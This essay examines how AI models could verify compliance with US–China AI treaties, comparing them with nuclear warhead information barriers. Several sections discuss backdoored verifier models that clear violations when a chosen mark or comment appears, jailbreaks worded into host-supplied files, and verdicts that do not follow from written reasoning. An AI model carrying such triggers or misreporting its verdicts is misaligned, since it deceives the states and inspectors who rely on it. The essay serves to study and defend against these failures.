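# Building an AI treaty verifier that both the inspected state and the inspector can trust

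## The verifier model and what each side fears from it

A treaty verifier is an AI model that reads one state's secret records of its AI work and shows a rival state only whether the first state kept an agreement. Researchers have proposed such models since at least 2024. The models are meant to get around an old problem in arms control, which is that the records that would prove a state's compliance are often the ones it most wants to hide. But somebody has to build the model, and neither state has much reason to trust one that the other built.

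Suppose that the United States and China agree not to train frontier models whose reasoning people cannot read. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists a rule of this kind among those that rival states might adopt. China then finishes a large training run, and the United States wants to know whether the run broke the rule. Cankaya expects coarse totals, such as the number of chips or the amount of computation, to give little information about compliance with rules like this one, so someone has to look at the training code, the data and the logs. But those files would show an American official how to build China's best model, and the official would still have that knowledge after the inspection.

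In this case China is the host, the state whose secret material is being examined, and the United States is the inspector, the state that wants to know whether the host complied. (Many technical papers call the host the prover and the inspector the verifier.) Here, "verifier" is short for the verifier model, which reads the files in the official's place. It runs on a sealed computer in the host's building and returns a verdict such as "compliant" or "not compliant". The files may include the new model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how a neural network behaves.

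The sealed computer and the rules for its use form an information barrier, meaning equipment and procedures that take in secret data and release only an agreed, non-secret result. The term comes from nuclear arms control, where engineers built such barriers for inspecting warheads. A barrier has to give two kinds of assurance, known in that field as authentication and certification. Authentication is how the inspector gains confidence that the verdict is correct, and certification is how the host gains confidence that the equipment does not release secrets.

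### Who builds it

Both sides would find a short conventional program easier to check than an AI model, and for some rules such a program is enough. Cankaya points out that checking whether a deployed system is on an approved list is unambiguous, and that rerunning a computation can show whether it produced the output the host claims. Other rules require judgement about whether a model's reasoning counts as readable, or whether a set of outputs amounts to a forbidden use. A person or a language model has to make those judgements, and the two states can wipe only the model's memory afterwards.

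Cankaya assumes the worst of both parties. The host is a government colluding with all its domestic companies to break the rules undetected. The inspector is also a government colluding with its companies, and it is trying to steal the host's weights, code and training data. Given these motives, what each side fears depends on who builds the verifier.

| Who builds the verifier | The host's secrets leak | A violation passes as compliant | An innocent host stands accused |
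|---|---|---|---|
| The host | Little fear: the host knows what it built | The inspector's main fear | Little fear of malice; honest error remains |
| The inspector | The host's main fear | Little fear of malice; honest error remains | The host fears a pretext for closer inspection |
| Both together | The host fears something the inspector slipped in | The inspector fears something the host slipped in | Both fear honest error, and a quarrel over its cause |
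| A third party | The host fears that the inspector has got to the builder | The inspector fears that the host has got to the builder | The host fears a biased or careless builder |

A host that builds the verifier can stop worrying about leaks, but it is then asking the inspector to accept the findings of a model that the host trained. The model could judge correctly in every test and report a violation as compliant only when the files contain a mark that the host chose in advance.

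If the inspector builds the verifier, the inspector need not worry that the host has rigged it to report compliance. But the host must then give its weights and code to a program built by the state that most wants them. Limiting the output to one word considerably reduces the risk of a leak, though each answer still reveals some information, and repeated questions reveal more.

If the two states build the verifier together, neither has sole control, but each has to vet everything the other contributes. A third party spares them that work only if both trust it, along with its government, staff and suppliers. There may be few candidates. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Donald Trump, after meeting Xi Jinping in November 2026, suggested that no other country was close to the United States and China in AI. The remark was as much a boast as an assessment, but a neutral state that wanted to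 supply a first-rate verifier might well have to start from an American or Chinese model.

Honest error appears in every row because no choice of builder removes it. It creates what Cankaya calls the attribution problem. A failed check does not show whether the cause was a covert violation, a flipped bit or a misjudged edge case. A cheating host can dismiss a real detection as a malfunction, while an inspector that treats every bug as a violation will soon wreck the agreement. Cankaya proposes a procedure, fixed in advance, for escalating disclosure and investigation until the two sides can attribute the anomaly to malice or to a fault. The draft leaves the details to negotiators.

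### A model in the role of trusted third party

The fullest account of how a model could mediate between two distrustful parties comes from outside arms control. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (Shumailov, Ramage et al., 2025) starts from a standard problem in cryptography. Several parties hold private data x₁, …, xₙ and want to learn the correct value of y = F(x₁, …, xₙ), for an agreed function F, without any party learning more about another's data than y reveals. Cryptographers have two established tools for this. In secure multi-party computation, the parties compute the answer together without showing each other their inputs. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party shows that a claim is true without revealing the data behind it. Both tools use more resources as the task grows, and both need an exact mathematical statement of the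 task, which a rule in ordinary language does not have.

Shumailov and colleagues therefore propose to give the data to a capable machine learning model in a locked-down setting, which they call a Trusted Capable Model Environment. The parties agree beforehand on the model, the prompt, and the limits on inputs and outputs. In one of their examples, a regulator wants to check that a business handles customers' personal data safely, and the business wants to keep its trade secrets. The two agree on a model and a prompt and hard-code both into the system. The model can read the company's code and database but not change them, and the system allows it to output only YES or NO. The American and Chinese problem above is similar, with a training run in place of the database and a treaty in place of the privacy promise.

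Such an environment has to meet three conditions: the model must retain nothing from the data it processes, information must flow only along fixed paths that the users can check, and the model must be both capable and trustworthy. The paper gives the hypothetical example of an open model built directly into hardware. The users compare radiographs of the device with its blueprints and place it inside a Faraday cage, an enclosure that blocks radio signals. They switch the power off and on to erase its memory, and they restrict its answers to, say, a number from 1 to 10.

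These precautions mostly help with certification, by making it hard for the machine to carry secrets out and by confirming that it contains the model the parties agreed on. They do much less for authentication, because a device that matches its blueprint perfectly will still clear a violation if the weights in the blueprint produce that answer.

Shumailov and colleagues assume that someone has already vetted the model and found it free of "known vulnerabilities and backdoors". A backdoor is deliberately planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal. The assumption may be reasonable between a regulator and a business, but between rival states it leaves out most of the dispute, because a backdoor planted by an intelligence service would not be a known one. They describe their guarantees as heuristic and weaker than those of cryptography. They also note that no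 standard exists for who should run the environment, and suggest a neutral party that all participants trust. They say little about who should train the model. Their usual example is Gemma, an open model from their own employer, Google, and a Chinese ministry would be unlikely to accept it as neutral.

The paper also reports a small test of competence. Gemini-1.5-Flash, a lightweight Google model from 2024, had to check whether proposed colourings of a thousand random graphs, each with 5 to 25 points, used no more than three colours and gave linked points different colours. It was right only 35 per cent of the time. When it approved a colouring, the colouring was correct 83 per cent of the time, but it approved only 14 per cent of the correct ones. A treaty verifier with those error rates would accuse most innocent hosts. The figures are no guide to the models of 2026, and language models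 are poorly suited to the task; this one did better when it wrote code to do the checking. Still, nobody had tampered with the model, and most of its errors were rejections of correct colourings.

### Proposals written for treaties

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a survey of ways Washington and Beijing could check each other's compliance, describes a similar idea. In what it calls "AI-powered zero-knowledge work", AI systems do a substantial amount of work on sensitive data and then output only a non-sensitive result. ("Zero-knowledge" here loosely means any procedure that reveals whether a claim is true and keeps the rest private.) Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility as medium and estimate that it would take one to four years from the paper's date of November 2024, which means late 2025 to late 2028.

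That estimate is rough and comes with two warnings. A model capable enough for a task may not be trustworthy, and models will have to resist jailbreaks (inputs crafted to make a model disregard its instructions) better than they did in 2024. Resistance to jailbreaks matters more in a treaty than in most settings because the host supplies the files the verifier reads and can word them as it likes.

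Scher and Thiergart give different answers about who should build the model, depending on its job. They suggest that countries "jointly design" an Evaluations Bot to test each other's AI systems. The design process would give both countries faith that the bot is competent and has no backdoor for leaking secrets. They do not describe this process, although all of the trust depends on it.

In their scheme for monitoring a model in daily use, country X develops a classifier, a program that sorts inputs and outputs into permitted and forbidden, and country Y has to run it on its own traffic. Y can verify that only a very small message, such as "permitted" or "not permitted", goes back to X. Y cannot examine the classifier or see its results, because that would make the classifier easier to evade.

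This is close to a purely inspector-built verifier. The host agrees not to look inside the program that reads its secrets and relies on the narrow return channel to protect them. An inspector might also gain from false accusations. Traffic marked "not permitted" can go on to further inspection, for instance by a multinational committee working on computers with no outside connection, and Scher and Thiergart concede that it may be hard to check flagged material without leaking sensitive information. The arrangement would therefore let an inspector build a classifier that errs towards "not permitted" on the material it wants someone to read, though they do not discuss this possibility.

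Cankaya describes the system around the verifier model. Devices on the network cables of the host's data centre convert the traffic into hashes, short fingerprints from which nobody can reconstruct the original, and send only the hashes to the inspector. The inspector later picks a random sample of the hashes. The host must enter the matching original data into a sealed auditing environment inside its own facility, where computers check the data against the hashes, rerun the recorded computation and screen it for compliance.

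Where the screening calls for judgement, Cankaya would use inspector agents, which are language models with software for examining records and reporting findings. The draft cites two early examples. Hausenloy and Li built an inspector on Claude, Anthropic's language model. It used readings such as power, memory use and temperature to estimate whether a machine was training a model or only running one, and how large the model was. It returned a verdict with a confidence level and the signals behind it, which is more than a wary host would want to disclose. The second example, a protocol named Agentic Witnessing, is closer to what a treaty needs because its language model reads private files and can return only True, False, Unsure or Error.

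Cankaya addresses distrust of the hardware by using at least three separate computing clusters in the auditing environment, one that the host trusts, one that the inspector trusts and one that a third party trusts. No result leaves until their outputs agree. Cankaya offers no comparable safeguard for the inspector agent. The draft specifies neither the screening software nor its criteria, and lists backdoor detection and resistance to hostile inputs among the open research questions. It does say that each side should always distrust software unless it made the software at home or can verify it formally, meaning by mathematical proof. No one can yet give such a proof for the judgement of a large language model, so this principle, applied literally, would leave each state trusting only an inspector agent it had made itself.

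None of this has visibly entered negotiations between the two leading AI powers. In September 2026 China and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and to open a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). After the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* mentions no provision for checking that promise, by a model or by any other means. Frudd records that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and of moderate regulation for safety, again without terms for verification. The two leaders expected to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami.

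## How nuclear arms control built instruments for both sides

Since at least the 1990s, engineers have worked on instruments that examine one state's secret nuclear warhead designs on behalf of another. Treaties between the United States and Russia have avoided this problem by counting missiles, submarines and bombers instead of measuring the warheads. Under New START, which limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads, inspectors could use only simple neutron counters, and mostly to confirm that an object was not nuclear, as *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) explains. A treaty that covered stored warheads, or warheads on their way to be taken apart, would need more capable instruments, because otherwise a state could hand over decoys for destruction and keep its weapons.

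Plutonium and uranium emit gamma rays and neutrons, so a detector outside a sealed container can reveal a lot about its contents, which is why the host objects to it. Researchers have two ways to get a useful answer from the readings without showing them to the inspector. The attribute method checks that an object has agreed properties, such as containing plutonium. The template method compares the object's radiation with that of a reference warhead.

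### From the warhead to the light

*Information Barriers and Authentication* (MacArthur and Wolford, 2001) describes the attribute method, in which detectors and a computer sit inside a protective shell. The computer turns the raw readings into quantities such as the mass of plutonium, and a second component compares each quantity with a threshold that the two states have agreed on and do not need to hide. A one-way link carries each yes-or-no result to a panel outside the shell, where a green light means that the object meets the threshold and a red light means that it does not. *Verification of Nuclear Weapon Dismantlement* (Anderson, Beach and Finney, 2012) reproduces a related American design that adds a "security watchdog", which reacts if someone opens the enclosure.

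One of those lights depends on the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239, which is low in weapons material. Göttsche and Kirchner (2014) explain how to measure it in *Measurement Techniques for Warhead Authentication with Attributes*. The detector records gamma rays near 640 kiloelectronvolts (keV), where the two isotopes and americium-241 all have lines within about six keV of one another, and software separates the overlapping peaks. Lower energies are less useful because shielding blocks them more easily, and the inspector may not know what shielding the container holds. At 150 keV, 0.3 millimetres of lead stops half the radiation, while at 600 keV it takes 5.2 millimetres. Plutonium also absorbs its own gamma rays, so they give only a minimum mass, and neutron counting measures mass better.

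The thresholds are a compromise too. At least one project considered a threshold of 500 grams of plutonium, and Göttsche and Kirchner suggest that its designers may have chosen a low figure so that real warheads would pass even behind undeclared shielding. A low threshold also keeps the true mass secret. But any lump of plutonium above 500 grams would pass the mass test, even if it had never been in a weapon.

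Even a single light can reveal more than the host intends. In *Information Theoretic Metric of Verification System Performance* (2020), Reinhardt, Hamel and colleagues imagined an object that contains caesium-137 and one of two other isotopes. The host wants to keep secret which of the two it contains, which is at most one bit of information. The barrier shows "Valid" if the count rate falls within an agreed range. With one badly chosen range, the answer could reveal nearly 0.8 of a bit in the worst case for the host. A narrower range revealed very little and still gave the inspector useful evidence.

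### Why the two assurances conflict

Either assurance is fairly easy to provide alone. A host that cares only about certification can lock the instrument away from all foreigners, and an inspector who cares only about authentication can ask to watch the detector signals and every intermediate result. MacArthur and Wolford insist that a barrier is useful only if it provides both. This is difficult because the shell that hides the data from the inspector would also hide any tampering.

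*Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* (Tolk 2007), a talk to a Norwegian study group on disarmament, lists what each side would do. For authentication, specialists read all the source code and compare the hardware with a trusted copy under X-rays and microscopes. Where possible, they make "blind buys", anonymous purchases of parts and software, so that an adversary does not know which items to alter. These purchases include compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine instructions. For certification, the host tests for radio signals, sound and stray signals on cables. It also looks for less obvious leaks, such as a quick count, from which the inspector can infer that the radiation source is strong.

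Once the host has certified an instrument, Tolk would let only trusted personnel near it unsupervised. This makes sense for the host, because an inspector left alone with the instrument could install a transmitter. But the host could also use time alone with it to rig the lights. Each side therefore wants to be the last to examine the equipment in private, but only one can be.

In most earlier projects, one side built the instrument and the other then had to accept it. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) gives an example in which the inspector built the equipment and one in which the host did. For most International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards inspections, the inspecting side designs and builds the equipment, and the host gets a chance to certify it. For the Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration,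 an American attribute system, the host built the equipment. In projects of that kind, the inspector's opportunity to check it is "often very constrained".

In a different proposed sequence, the two states design the instrument together, and the host certifies several copies. The inspector picks one copy at random for the inspection and takes at least one other home to examine. The two sides then test the chosen copy on site and use it to measure the warhead. They jointly seal any remaining copies and keep them as spares.

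### Designing it together and keeping it simple

In joint design, engineers from both states agree on every part and build and test the equipment together as far as they can, and each side keeps an identical reference copy. Neither side may include a "black box", meaning any component or procedure that the other does not fully understand. This reassures both sides, and it should cause less friction than one might expect. MacArthur and colleagues listed what each side wants from a design, and the two lists were almost the same. Both call for simple, modular equipment with complete documentation. The host also wants the equipment to hold no secret data once the power is off and to release none if it fails, while the inspector worries more about who can access a machine in the host's building.

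The timing matters because some early choices are hard to undo. MacArthur and Wolford warn that an instrument can be almost impossible to authenticate later if it contains several types of computer or has functions the task does not need.

An agreed blueprint does not guarantee that the machine used for the inspection matches it. Philippe, Glaser and colleagues raised this objection in a paper for the proceedings of an Institute of Nuclear Materials Management workshop, *Information Analysis Technologies, Techniques and Methods for Safeguards, Nonproliferation and Arms Control* (2014). The host will probably still supply the parts and load the software. It can also secretly search the shared design for weaknesses, and the inspector cannot stop it.

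MacArthur and colleagues assume that both states are committed to the agreement and want the instrument to work, and they leave other cases out of scope. Given that assumption, it helps the inspector that either side can veto a design and that today's host will be the inspector on the return visit, which discourages the host from exploiting its position. For AI, Cankaya assumes that both governments are trying to cheat. That would remove the goodwill that the joint design meetings depend on, but the veto and the return visit would remain.

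There is little practical experience with joint design. MacArthur and colleagues cite AVNG, a Russian attribute system that measured neutrons and gamma rays, as a partial demonstration, but concede that the project explored some of the issues without being a true joint development. Britain and Norway developed an information barrier for checking plutonium with the 640 keV method. In tests, its software and an older American program, Pu600, both gave what Göttsche and Kirchner call "rather satisfactory results", though with some bias. Those tests concern accuracy when nobody is cheating. The INMM paper cites the British and Norwegian work as proof that engineers can build a strong barrier, but expresses doubt that any electronic barrier would convince "truly skeptical" parties. Because Britain and Norway are NATO allies, their project could not show whether one would.

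Simplicity makes both kinds of inspection easier, because a small machine has fewer places to hide anything. In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (2019), Princeton researchers used the 6502, a processor from 1975 that powered the Apple II home computer. It has roughly 3,500 transistors, compared with billions in a current processor, and its features are large enough to examine under a microscope. Its age also helps, because nobody designing a chip for home computers in 1975 had reason to sabotage a warhead inspection decades later. A related proposal stores the reference measurement on punched cards, so that secret data exist in electronic form only while the machine is switched on.

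Others had already looked for a processor that both sides could accept. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's reading list, *Information Protection & Information Barriers*, includes a 2001 study of CIVET, an American design for a "trusted processor". Engineers from a Russian weapons laboratory and Sandia National Laboratories in the United States presented the trusted processor as the successor to the information barrier in *Trusted Processor* (Kryukov, Talantov and colleagues, 2007). They thought the older approach was flawed because designers had to strike a careful balance between the information the barrier kept and the information it filtered out.

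Even with simple hardware, the inspector has to worry that the chip may not match the agreed drawings and that someone could hide harmful behavior even in a short program. Marleau (2015), in *Authentication Issues in Zero Knowledge Protocols*, mentions "Underhanded-C", a reference to a contest for writing code that looks innocent but does something malicious. A simple processor such as the 6502 is adequate for comparing radiation readings, but it cannot run a neural network with billions of weights.

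### Random copies and the last look

Random selection is meant to settle the argument over who examines the instrument last. The host certifies every copy, so it can trust whichever one the inspector picks for use on the warhead. The inspector never examines that copy but takes others home, where specialists can cut them open. This reveals nothing secret, because those copies have never been near a warhead.

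The INMM paper considers an inspector who chooses one of ten circuits for the inspection and can later take the other nine apart. If the host has rigged one circuit, there is a one in ten chance that the inspector uses it in the inspection and a nine in ten chance that it is among those the inspector can take apart. If the host rigs two or more, at least one is certain to be among them. These are poor odds for a state that would face serious consequences if caught.

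But they work only if the inspector can recognise a rigged circuit. The INMM paper describes changes to the dopants, the traces of other elements that give silicon its electrical properties, and in 2014 Philippe, Glaser and colleagues considered such changes undetectable. A host that altered all ten circuits this way could let the inspector choose freely without being caught. Other alterations take effect only as transistors age or at a certain temperature, so laboratory tests may never trigger them.

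Ordinary testing has the same weakness. Tolk warns that it will not find a "hidden switch", which lets an adversary make the equipment work correctly in tests and give altered results in use. The equivalent in an AI model is called a backdoor. On-site tests are a particularly weak defence in warhead inspections. The natural test is to measure an object whose contents the machine's designer does not know, but the test objects would contain kilograms of plutonium or uranium and would belong to the host. MacArthur and colleagues find it hard to imagine how an inspector could place one in the machine without the host knowing which object it was. They suggest using a generator that imitates the detector's electrical pulses, which would test the electronics but not the detectors.

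Custody is the other weak point. The host has to guard the copies from certification until the inspection, or it will lose confidence in them. From the moment of selection, the inspector must also watch both the copy for the inspection and the copy on its way home. The inspection copy is in a building the host controls, so the inspector relies on seals and enclosures that reveal tampering. MacArthur and colleagues admit that these arrangements could become cumbersome and expensive, and that how to carry out random selection in practice was not well understood.

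Once the machine has measured a real warhead, the host will not normally let the inspector examine it again, because it may have recorded secrets. If a circuit misbehaved only during that measurement, the inspector would see a green light and be unable to open the machine to check it. Random selection cannot solve this problem, because Tolk rules it out for any system that has already measured a sensitive item.

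### Hardware from the host, firmware from the inspector

Another option is to divide the instrument so that each side supplies the part it worries about most. *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment* (Benz and Tolk, 2018) proposes an architecture in which one state can trust a module that the other provides. Benz and Tolk note that programmable devices make the problem harder, and believe their approach could be a major breakthrough.

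*Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2024) gives a more specific version. The design builds on the Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS), which Sandia developed more than twenty years earlier. TRIS had a "red" side, which handled the secret measurement, and a "black" side, which received only the non-sensitive result and communicated with the user. In the new design, the host provides the red hardware and the inspector provides the red firmware, the program stored in that hardware. Each state also provides its own black side.

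The host gains the most from owning the hardware. It knows that the circuits handling its secrets contain no foreign transmitter. Marleau expects a host to insist on owning and strongly vetting any digital computer in the system. The inspector knows what calculation the firmware specifies and can read the answer on equipment brought from home.

Each side still has to check the other's part, though. The host's hardware might not run the inspector's firmware faithfully, or might change the answer before passing it on. The inspector's firmware might hide secret data in the answers it is allowed to give. The host can read a short program for signs of this, but the inspector has the same difficulty as before in confirming that a modern chip does what it should. Brotz and colleagues present their system as a design concept, so the case for it still rests on reasoning.

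### Comparing warheads without trusted electronics

In 2014 Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed avoiding the problem by never recording the secret. Their method is a physical zero-knowledge proof, which the INMM paper explains with marbles. Alice wants to convince Bob that two cups hold the same number of marbles, some number X up to 100, without telling him X. She prepares two buckets that each hold 100 − X marbles. Bob decides which cup to pour into which bucket, then counts the marbles in each bucket. If Alice is honest, he finds 100 in both and learns nothing about X. If the cups differ, Bob has at least an even chance of finding a wrong total, however she fills the buckets. After five rounds, her chance of escaping detection is at most 1 in 32.

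In a warhead inspection, the cups stand for a reference warhead and the object under inspection, and the buckets stand for two sets of detectors. The host loads both sets in advance with the negative of the image it expects, and the inspector decides which set goes with which object. A beam of neutrons then passes through each object into its detectors. If the objects match and the host has loaded the detectors honestly, both final images are uniform.

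Real neutron counts fluctuate, and the fluctuations could reveal something about the object. The host therefore adds matching noise to the preload. Neutron counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, and the sum of two independent Poisson counts is also Poisson. If the preload has a mean of N − m and the measurement adds a mean of m, the total has a mean of N and a variance of N, whatever m is. Both sides know N beforehand, so the inspector learns nothing about m from the total or its noise.

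The detectors need no electronics. One type is a gel full of tiny droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons strike them. After an honest measurement the detectors hold no secret, so the inspector can examine them freely, which solves the worst problem of the electronic barrier.

In simulations with 367 detectors, about 1,000 counts per detector were enough to detect that someone had removed or replaced a large amount of material. But it might take 32,000 counts to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting that lead had replaced 7 per cent of an eight-kilogram tungsten test object. Two years later, in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) demonstrated the technique with real detectors and confirmed that two objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition.

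The host takes one new risk. If it accidentally loads the detectors wrongly, the final image may show part of the design, so the INMM paper suggests adding a fail-safe. The inspector has larger doubts. Marleau points out that the host owns the preloaded detectors, the measurement and the result, and asks how an inspector can know that a relevant measurement took place. Choosing which detectors go with which object helps, but the method shows only that two objects match, so two identical decoys would pass. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) notes that every template method depends on the reference being a genuine warhead, and that someone has to establish this by other means.

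### How far the work has got

No treaty has yet used any of these systems to measure a warhead. Reinhardt and colleagues note that neither START nor New START provided for such measurements. In 2023, *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* still described the ideal protocol as not fully worked out, despite decades of research.

Cankaya draws a discouraging lesson for AI from this record, writing that thirty years of attempts to build electronics both sides could trust failed for anything more complex than extremely minimal, single-task chips. In support, Cankaya quotes a statement, credited only to "one review", that there is "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system". The quotation probably comes from the linked paper, *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (Kemp, Danagoulian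 and colleagues, 2016). That paper is a research article rather than a review, and it proposes a way to protect warhead measurements without electronics or software, which gave its authors a strong reason to stress the weakness of electronic systems.

Later work nevertheless supports them. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) reports that nobody can yet inspect modern digital hardware completely, because its features are less than a thousandth of a millimetre across. The paper describes a barrier built from analogue components, which are easier to inspect. In a template comparison, the barrier rejected with high confidence a decoy that used depleted uranium in place of highly enriched uranium.

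## Why a neural network cannot be checked like a simple instrument

The 6502 processor in Princeton's warhead instrument can address only 65,536 bytes of memory at a time. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small language model from Meta, has eight billion weights, which at two bytes each fill more than 240,000 times as much space. Engineers wrote the instrument's program to follow specified rules, such as "show a green light if the plutonium exceeds 500 grams". The model's weights came from a training procedure that adjusted them until the model's answers scored well. People specify how models learn but not what they learn, as Barez, Wu and colleagues point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

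The verifier's task is also vaguer than a simple instrument's. Two honest experts could disagree about whether a model's reasoning is readable, and Shumailov and colleagues accept that nobody can fully prove a model correct on a task stated in ordinary language.

An inspector who takes a simple barrier apart can establish in one examination whether the copy is the agreed one, whether it runs as designed, and whether the design does what its makers claim. With a verifier model, each of these questions needs a different method, and good methods exist only for the first two.

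### The right copy, correctly run

The hashes that can record a data centre's traffic can also identify a file of weights. Changing one bit of one weight changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash if the hash function is sound. The two states can agree on a hash, and each can recompute it with its own software before every inspection.

A hash works better than a seal because it depends only on the file's contents, no matter who has held the file. A file of weights has no equivalent of the altered dopants that could fool an inspector's microscope, though such dopants could still affect the chip that runs the network.

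The states can check the run by repeating it, but the results may differ slightly because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. Cankaya would have the host record the type of chip, the exact weights, the division of work between chips, the software versions and the number of requests processed together. Another machine can then reproduce the rounding exactly, as Cankaya has demonstrated with Qwen3 4B, a Chinese model with four billion weights. Cankaya proposes this for checking the host's own AI work, but the same method should work for the verifier's verdicts.

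The machine that repeats the run does not have to be trustworthy. In Cankaya's design, a fast, untrusted chip does the calculation and a small trusted device compares the result with the host's claim. The device never sends the host's claim to the chip, so the chip cannot copy the expected answer. The checking device in TrustGuard, an earlier system that checks a processor's output in a similar way, needed only 3,543 lines of hardware code, which Cankaya considers short enough for formal verification.

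A zero-knowledge proof could eventually replace the second run. Cankaya cites zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-weight Llama model over 2,048 tokens, or word fragments. The logs of a large training run would be far longer than 2,048 tokens.

None of these methods can show that the verifier was designed honestly. If the agreed weights make the verifier clear any file containing a certain comment, the hash will still match and the second run will clear the file again.

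### What a proof can cover

For a neural network, formal verification is the closest equivalent to reading a simple instrument's program. Verification software takes a network, a set of possible inputs and a condition on the output. It tries to prove that the output meets the condition for every input in the set, or to find an input for which it does not.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how well the best tools can prove that a network meets a condition or find a counterexample. The winner settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The largest network was an image classifier with 138 million weights, about a sixtieth of the size of Llama-3.1-8B. For that network, the tools had to determine whether slight changes to the pixels, in some cases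 to just one pixel, could change the label.

The competition's sentence classifiers are much smaller, with about 4,000 weights, and each takes a list of 30 numbers as input rather than text. The list is derived from the numerical output of a separate language model, which processes the sentence first. The proof covers only what the classifier does with the list, so it does not cover most of the text processing.

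Two rival states would also have to trust the proving software. In a competition for such software, a tool called NeuralSAT came fourth despite giving 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that other software can check, and rival states would surely want such proofs too.

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, tried something closer to certifying a treaty verifier. They trained three models, including a version of Llama-3.1-8B, to judge whether text was toxic. They did not attempt a proof for a whole model, because the approximations in such proofs grow looser with each layer until the result means little. There is also no good way to define a "small change" to a sentence, since one word can reverse its meaning.

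They therefore examined only the last step. By then the model has reduced the text to a list of numbers xᵢ. It multiplies each by a weight wᵢ, adds the results and a constant b, and flags the text if the total is high enough. Kezins and colleagues ran 10,000 toxic texts through each model and drew a box around the resulting lists, with a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ for each number. The lowest total anywhere in the box is

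z_min = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b.

If z_min is high enough, the model will flag every point in the box. In every arrangement of boxes tested, all three models failed to flag at least one point in a box.

Kezins and colleagues call these points safety holes, but the term may be too strong, because a box can include points that no real text would produce. The researchers could not turn the points back into text to check. Finding no such points would not have proved much either, because the single box for the Llama model contained only 23 per cent of the toxic texts in a trial on texts not used to build it.

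*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) describes another method, which has worked on far larger models, with 4 billion to 70 billion weights, but covers only one prompt at a time. It calculates proven lower and upper bounds on the probability that a model will give an acceptable response to that prompt. The program explores the most probable responses first. The lower bound is the total probability of the acceptable responses found so far, and the upper bound is 1 minus the total for the unacceptable ones.

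A treaty verifier that answers in one word is hard to check because it has so many possible inputs, even though it has few possible responses. The host chooses the files, and a bound for one set of files does not apply to another. Someone must also know the right verdict for those files before calling a response acceptable.

Wadhwa and colleagues extend the method to random samples of prompts. They found, with 95 per cent confidence, that at least 42 per cent of one family of hostile prompts were risky for every model and task they tested. But a cheating host looks for the rare input that works instead of choosing files at random. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier methods for estimating rare behaviour do not guarantee accuracy.

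Even with better tools, a proof would need an exact condition to prove. If the two states could write down exactly which files deserve the verdict "compliant", they could put that rule into an ordinary program and would not need the model. Without such a rule, they might still prove something weaker, such as that renaming a variable or editing a comment never changes the verdict. That would rule out some kinds of cheating, but none of the results above comes close to such a proof for a model with billions of weights.

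### Reading the model's computations

Interpretability researchers try to infer what a network is doing from its internal activity. By mid-2024 they could extract "features" from models with billions of weights. Features are patterns of activity that often correspond to recognisable concepts. An inspector could use these tools to search a verifier for suspicious concepts, but finding none would be much weaker evidence than finding one, because the tools recover only part of what the model computes.

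Barez and colleagues are unsure whether current methods can catch the serious failures that ordinary testing misses. One problem they list is that the features can vary with the random seed, the arbitrary starting point of the extraction software. Two states could therefore study the same weights and produce different lists of concepts.

Researchers can completely understand only tiny networks. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. Several of them have the task of finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. For a network with 10 weights and a list of two numbers, ARC's researchers could work out from the weights alone that it would fail about once in 13,000 tries, which is very close to the measured rate. They more or less understood a network with 32 weights but not one with 432,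 although they identified what several of its neurons do.

ARC's researchers want to predict a network's accuracy by reasoning from its structure, at least as efficiently as by running it on random examples. An inspector might accept a less demanding standard, but would still need to know that the part nobody understood contained no exceptions favoring the inspected state.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes an attempt to use this kind of understanding to prove how well a model performs. The researchers proved minimum accuracies for transformers, the type of network behind most language models, but only for one-layer transformers doing a toy task. Better understanding made the proofs shorter. The main obstacle was that small errors accumulated and had no pattern a proof could exploit.

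### Failures that nobody planted

An honest builder can still produce a bad verifier. ARC's 432-weight network gives the wrong answer nearly one time in twenty, though nobody intended it to. A treaty verifier will also have unintended weaknesses, and a host that discovers one can use it just as it would a planted backdoor. Inspectors who later find the weakness may be unable to tell whether anyone put it there.

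Checking the reasoning that the verifier writes out inside the barrier may not be enough, because that reasoning may not determine the verdict. Wadhwa and colleagues measured how well the answers of two reasoning models followed from their written reasoning, and the results differed greatly between tasks and between models.

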